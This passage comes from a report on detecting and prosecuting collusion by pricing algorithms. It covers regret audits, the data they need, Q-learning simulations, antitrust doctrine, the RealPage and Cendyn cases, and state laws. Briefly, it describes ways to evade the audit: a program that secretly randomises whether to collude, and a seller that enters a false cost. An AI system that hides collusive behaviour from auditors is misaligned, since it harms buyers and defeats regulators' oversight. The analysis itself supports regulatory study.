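Each estimate is very noisy. In the example, the daily figure for a price of 5 is either 0 or about 150, although the true value is 15. The less often the program tries a price, the larger these swings become. If sales in each round lie between 0 and 1, Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit is reliable once the number of rounds is at least

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

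where k is the number of prices, p_max is the highest price, π is the lowest probability of any price the program uses, and α is the accepted probability of a wrong verdict. A seller with a regret below r then passes, and one with a regret above 2r at every plausible cost fails, each with a probability of at least 1 − α. There is no guarantee between these levels.

With a highest price of 1 and an α of 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

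| Number of prices | Lowest probability of a price | Target regret r | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.05 | 5 million |
| 10 | 5% | 0.05 | 290 million |
| 10 | 5% | 0.01 | 7.3 billion |
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 | 170 billion |

A petrol station that set a new price ten times a day would need about 1,400 years to reach the number in the first row. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales, and they leave reducing the amount of data it needs to future work.

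The formula gives a sufficient amount of data, so a tighter analysis might show that less is enough. But a seller cannot benefit from this under the current rules, because the error margin in step 4 comes from the same calculation. With fewer than about a quarter of the rounds in the table, the margin alone exceeds 2r, and every seller fails.

More random pricing would reduce the amount of data the audit needs, but it costs the seller money. With ten prices and a probability of at least 1% for each, the program has to price at random in 10% of rounds. The 2024 paper guarantees only that this adds no more than 0.10 to the seller's regret, which is ten times a target of 0.01. The actual increase may be much smaller, but a competitive seller could fail the audit because of the random pricing it requires.

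The auditor also needs a record of the program's probabilities of charging each price, which a seller may not have or may not want to share. The 2025 paper shows that if these probabilities change slowly, the auditor can estimate them from how often the seller charged each price within a limited period. The paper does not provide a test for whether they change slowly.

### Why judge one seller at a time?

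The auditor needs no data on rivals' prices or costs, because rivals matter only through their effect on the seller's own sales, which the auditor's data already reflect. Hartline and colleagues consider this essential, because a seller should always be able to follow the rules, whatever its rivals do.

Because the audit judges each seller separately, it also avoids treating similar price movements as suspicious. Sellers with the same information, like the umbrella sellers who buy a weather forecast, pass the audit if each of their prices is a good reply to demand on the days they charge it. The audit's benchmark is correlated equilibrium, not the static Nash price.

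The auditor has to use swap regret because a seller with private information can hide high prices from a test based on the best single price. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer's valuation of each product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose instead the second seller always charges 0.66. The first seller can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

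The first seller earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so the seller has no external regret. But the seller would have earned about 0.013 more per buyer by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it has positive swap regret. The 2025 paper adds that private information is not necessary. It gives an example of a market in which both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium while their external regret shrinks to zero.

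A test of one seller can only judge that seller's conduct. In the example from an earlier section, it fails the seller that sets random prices and passes the learner that responds to it, although buyers pay both a high price. The test also judges one run of a program rather than the program itself. If a program secretly tosses a coin before the first round to decide whether to collude, and the coin comes up for competition, the seller passes. Hartline and colleagues prove that no auditor could do better from the data alone, since the data don't show what the program would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

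### Who fails and who passes by mistake?

A seller that prices badly fails the test even if it has never colluded. Hartline and colleagues do not think this is a serious problem, because good pricing programs are readily available and a firm that wants to maximize profit has little reason to use a bad one. This argument is more convincing for a large online retailer than for a small shop.

The audit can also fail a seller for charging too little. In the worked example, a seller with a cost of 5 has a regret of 2 because it charged 6 when 7 would have been more profitable. The lower price benefits buyers, but regret measures only the seller's lost profit. An auditor looking for harm to buyers should therefore check whether the more profitable price was higher or lower than the one the seller charged.

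The opposite mistake occurs when the range of plausible costs is too wide. In the worked example, a seller with a cost of 2 that charges 6 would earn more by charging 5, but it passes if the auditor considers a cost of 3 plausible. Hartline and colleagues tested how easily this happens with two Q-learning programs that have no memory of past prices. The sellers had costs of 0.10 and 0.20, buyers had the same valuations as in the previous example, and the programs chose among 19 prices for a million rounds. In most runs, they settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable equilibrium.

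The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only about 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the auditor would flag the seller if the cost were known precisely, but pass it if the auditor thought a cost of 0.30 was possible. Regret is lower at the higher cost because, under the demand formula, the best reply to a rival's price of 0.65 is about (0.94 + c)/2 for a seller with cost c, so 0.60 is the best price for a seller with a cost of about 0.26.

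This comparison leaves out the error margin. The programs chose a random price in only 1% of rounds, so they tried some prices about once in 1,900 rounds. At that rate, a million rounds would be far too few for any seller to pass the full audit. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if the auditor had much more data.

It also shows that high prices can cause very little regret. The first seller charged 20% more than the equilibrium price, yet switching to its best reply would have raised its profit by only about 4%. An auditor has to set a low threshold to catch such a seller, which greatly increases the data needed.

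The original example market shows how precisely an auditor needs to know the cost, which is really 1. The next table gives the cost at which each common price would be a seller's best reply:

| Price charged by both sellers | Price index | Cost at which the price is competitive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.60 | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| 1.77 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| 1.925 | 1.00 | 1.53 |

An auditor who can rule out costs above 1.30 could in principle catch sellers charging the monopoly price or 1.77, the price that Calvano and colleagues' programs typically reached. An auditor who knows the cost only to within 10% would have to pass two sellers who both charge 1.56, a price that gives them a profit gain of about 0.3.

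The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same in every round. A petrol station's fuel costs change all the time, so the auditor would have to know those changes or use short periods, which contain even less data. Hartline and colleagues mention Chassang and co-authors' test for procurement auctions, which allows a different cost in every round. But the test covers only changes that raise or lower all of a firm's bids by the same proportion, and it requires every firm's bids.

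Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators could narrow the range of plausible costs by investigating the seller and its market, and by requiring third-party pricing software to record the cost each seller enters. That record would have exposed the Q-learning seller, whose program had the correct cost of 0.10, but it would not expose a seller who enters a false cost of 0.30 and lets the program find the best price for that cost.

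## Does the law treat prices above the benchmark as collusion?

US antitrust law has no general rule against charging more than the competitive price, so a seller that fails the audit in the previous section has not necessarily broken it. The main US law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. In July 2026, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, restated in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* that plaintiffs must show an agreement, which judges also describe as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

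Courts presume that price agreements between competitors are harmful, but they judge most other restraints by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of an agreement, so they can rely on circumstantial evidence. Similar prices are not enough, and plaintiffs also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, behavior that would make no sense in a competitive market, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. The Third Circuit accepts that a few large firms may keep prices above competitive levels without any agreement.

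The legal test depends on whether competitors agreed, so it matches neither definition of collusion used by researchers. Programs that learn to punish each other's price cuts meet the strategy-based definition, but their owners may not have agreed to anything. If two managers do agree on a price, they break the law even if the agreement fails and they earn no extra profit.

European Union law is somewhat broader because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. But in its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court of Justice held that parallel behavior does not prove such a practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation. Article 102 prohibits unfairly high prices, but only when dominant firms charge them.

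### Why courts tolerate tacit collusion

Tacit collusion can cost buyers as much as a cartel, but US law permits it. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that tacit collusion is hard to prove. If two hotels raise their rates in the same week, they may be following each other, or both may be responding to higher wages. The second is that courts lack a good remedy. They could set prices themselves or stop firms from publishing them, but judges are poorly placed to regulate prices, and buyers need published prices.

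Sethi argues that neither reason holds for algorithms. Experts can examine and test a program, and a court can order a firm to stop using a collusive one without telling it what to charge. Sethi proposes a different test for each of three situations, which the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke had distinguished:

| Situation | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Programmers write a collusive rule into each firm's own program | Experts search the code for rules that make the firm's price depend on its rivals' prices |
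| Separate programs learn to collude | Experts run the program in a simulated market and check whether it regularly learns to reward and punish |
| Rivals use the same outside pricing service | Economists check whether subscribers' average price rises with the number of subscribers |

These tests would make collusion easier to prove, but they would be less reliable than Sethi suggests. A simulation's result depends on the rival, costs and demand that the expert chooses. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's high-pricing programs lost most of their profit gain when they were paired with new rivals, so the same program could fail the test with one rival and pass it with another.

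The test for shared services can also misclassify better pricing as collusion. Suppose landlords had been charging too little by mistake, and the software corrected each landlord's rent separately. Each correction would make it profitable for the other subscribers to charge slightly more, so the average rent would rise with every new subscriber even without coordination.

### Harrington's proposal to prohibit certain programs

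Harrington had proposed testing programs in 2018, but he disagrees with Sethi about existing law. Sethi thinks Section 1 already covers collusion by algorithms, as a form of "tacit agreement". Harrington thinks it does not cover managers who independently install learning programs, because they have neither communicated nor committed to a common plan. He therefore proposes a new prohibition on pricing algorithms with certain collusive properties.

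He argues that courts look for communication because a reward-punishment scheme between human managers exists only in their heads, so courts need something the managers said or wrote to find out why they set their prices. A program's strategy, by contrast, is in its code. Investigators could read the code or, if it is too complex, feed the program invented market data and record the prices it chooses. A high price would not be an offense in itself.

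In the example market with two sellers, investigators could give a program two price histories. In the first, both sellers charged the monopoly price of 1.925 yesterday. In the second, the rival cut its price to 1.66.

| Program | Price after the rival charged 1.925 | Price after the rival charged 1.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes price cuts | 1.925 | 1.473 |
| Gives the best reply to yesterday's price | 1.66 | 1.55 |

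Both programs lower their price after a cut, so this response alone does not identify the colluding one. It is more telling that the first program does not undercut a rival that charges 1.925, although it would earn more that day by charging 1.66. But investigators need to know costs and demand to calculate that 1.66 is the best reply, so Harrington's proposal still faces the benchmark problem, though in designing the test rather than in court.

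The proposal would also leave some high prices legal, such as those of a program without memory that is stuck at 1.925 and does not react to past prices. Harrington says it is an open question whether his approach is practical, and he suggests research to find out which properties the law should prohibit.

### Casino-hotels that shared a pricing program

The July 2026 decision concerned a lawsuit by hotel guests against several Atlantic City casino-hotels and Cendyn, the company behind the pricing program Rainmaker. The guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker non-public data on its room prices and occupancy. The program allegedly combined this with the same kind of data from competitors and recommended a rate to each hotel several times a day. The hotels could override the recommendations, but Cendyn allegedly discouraged this and scored them on how often they did it. According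 to the complaint, the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations.

The guests described a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which Cendyn was the hub and the hotels were the spokes. Such a conspiracy also needs a rim, an agreement among the competitors. The trial court found no rim and dismissed the case. It noted that the hotels had adopted the software at different times over fourteen years and still controlled their own prices, and that the guests had not shown that the hotels pooled their data.

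The Third Circuit reversed this decision. It held that shared software and parallel changes in prices and occupancy were together enough to show parallel conduct, and then turned to the plus factors. Rising prices mattered mainly because the hotels' occupancy was falling. It dropped by 8% between 2017 and 2019, while their room revenue rose by about 22%. An empty room is especially costly for a casino-hotel because guests also gamble, and in 2019 casinos brought in about 55% of the industry's revenue, compared with only about 19% from rooms. The judges reasoned that a hotel would keep its rates up in these conditions only if it knew its rivals would not undercut it, and wrote that they could "think of no other explanation".

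The hotels' higher rates and revenue could have causes other than collusion. A program that maximized room revenue and ignored gambling would set rates too high for a casino-hotel, even one without competitors. One of the hotels, Hard Rock, opened only in 2018, so its rooms may account for part of the increase in combined revenue. The complaint also alleged that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, but US consumer prices rose by about 14% over those years. None of these figures compares the rates with an estimate of the competitive price.

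The court decided only that the guests' claim was plausible enough to proceed, so it did not need such an estimate. It assumed their allegations were true and did not decide how Rainmaker works. The guests now have to find evidence. If they succeed, the hotels' liability will depend on an agreement, and shared data and rising prices will serve as evidence of it.

According to *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, this was the first time a federal appeals court had let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. In 2025, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a similar case about hotels in Las Vegas. Sethi describes that ruling as holding that competitors do not make an agreement merely by subscribing to the same recommendation service. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling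 in April 2026.

The results may differ because of what the plaintiffs alleged about data. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that such claims can survive if competitors allegedly pooled sensitive, non-public data, and that claims of an agreement between competitors fail otherwise. That standard would exclude the programs in most of the simulations, such as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers, whose only data on their rivals were past prices visible to any shopper.

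### New laws in California and New York

Under California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, liability still requires an agreement, except in cases of coercion, and does not require prices above a benchmark. The law covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data. It is illegal to use or distribute such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to do so while coercing another person into adopting the recommended price. The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent behavior.

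New York's law applies only to housing but is stricter. Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, describes it as an amendment to the state's antitrust law that bars residential landlords from setting rents with pricing algorithms. It took effect on December 15, 2025. According to Newsday, it covers software that recommends rents, renewal terms or "ideal occupancy levels". CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge* reports that it also prohibits pooling landlords' data of any type to set prices. Liability therefore depends on shared data and how the software uses them, so a landlord who charged a competitive rent could still break the law.

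A federal judge has temporarily blocked enforcement of part of the New York law. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, sued the state, arguing that the law restricts its freedom of speech. The judge found the company "marginally" likely to win on this point, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state asked the judge to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage opposed the request in the fall of 2026.

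Hartline and colleagues object to both states' laws because they try to suppress implicit communication between algorithms. They argue that competitive learning can itself generate valuable information, so a rule against all such information could stop algorithms from learning to compete. This is a good argument against requiring algorithms to be completely independent, but it has less force against a ban on pooling data, because an algorithm can still learn from its own landlord's rents and vacancies.

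### The RealPage cases

RealPage is also at the center of the largest group of US cases about pricing software. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that renters sued the company and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023. The renters alleged that the software helped landlords collude. The US government and several states later brought their own case, alleging that RealPage used landlords' non-public data to recommend rents to their competitors.

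The federal government settled with RealPage in November 2025. The Justice Department lists the main terms:

- The software may no longer use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned the prices of competing landlords.
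- A court-appointed monitor checks whether the company complies.

RealPage's settlement with the DOJ sets no maximum rent. Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a judge approved it in May 2026. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The company can still use public rents, so the settlement would not necessarily prevent programs from learning to collude tacitly from each other's visible prices.

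Nine states are continuing their antitrust case against RealPage after a court refused to dismiss it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (October 2, 2026). The states allege that rents were higher than in a competitive market but base their claim on the sharing of sensitive data and cooperation between landlords.

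The renters' case has largely ended. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp reports. The judge had ruled in July that these deals bar five other attorneys general from seeking compensation for their residents. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* explains that they can still seek fines and court orders. The settlements do not establish how much of any rent was due to the software, because the parties agreed on a sum instead of having a court decide.

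### The benchmark in damages

A court that has to decide on compensation does need a benchmark. In a price-fixing case, the usual measure of harm is the overcharge, the difference between the price buyers paid and the "but-for" price they would have paid without the illegal agreement:

damages = (price paid − but-for price) × units bought

US law generally lets injured buyers claim three times the overcharge, which is the difference between the price they paid and the price they would have paid without collusion (the but-for price). Economists estimate the but-for price by comparing the market with an earlier period or a similar market, or by using a statistical model that accounts for changes in costs and demand.

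The but-for price is not always the static Nash price. The law permits tacit collusion, so if sellers would have kept prices high without an agreement, the but-for price may itself be supra-competitive. Suppose two sellers in the example market illegally agreed to charge 1.77. The next table shows what a buyer could claim for each unit under different assumptions:

| Assumption about the but-for price | But-for price | Overcharge | Three times the overcharge |
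|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 1.000 | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| Static Nash price, if a unit costs 1 | 1.473 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Static Nash price, if a unit costs 1.14 | 1.600 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Tacit collusion at a slightly lower price | 1.700 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Tacit collusion at the same price | 1.770 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the cost estimate by 14% raises the static Nash price by 9% but cuts the damages by 43%. An error in the benchmark changes the damages by a larger percentage when the overcharge is small. According to the Atlantic City complaint, average room rates rose by about $15 at one hotel and $60 at another between 2017 and 2019. If higher costs would have raised both rates by $10 anyway, using the 2017 rates as the benchmark would make the estimated overcharge three times too large at the first hotel but only a fifth too large at the second.

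Damages based on a correct but-for price still leave out part of the harm, because people who were priced out usually receive no compensation. In the example market, raising both prices from 1.473 to 1.77 costs buyers 0.266 in total, of which 0.248 is the overcharge on the units they still buy.

An error in the benchmark can also determine whether buyers win at all. If the error makes the estimated but-for price as high as the price they paid, they cannot show that the agreement cost them anything. The government could still prosecute the sellers, because the agreement is illegal whether or not it raised prices.
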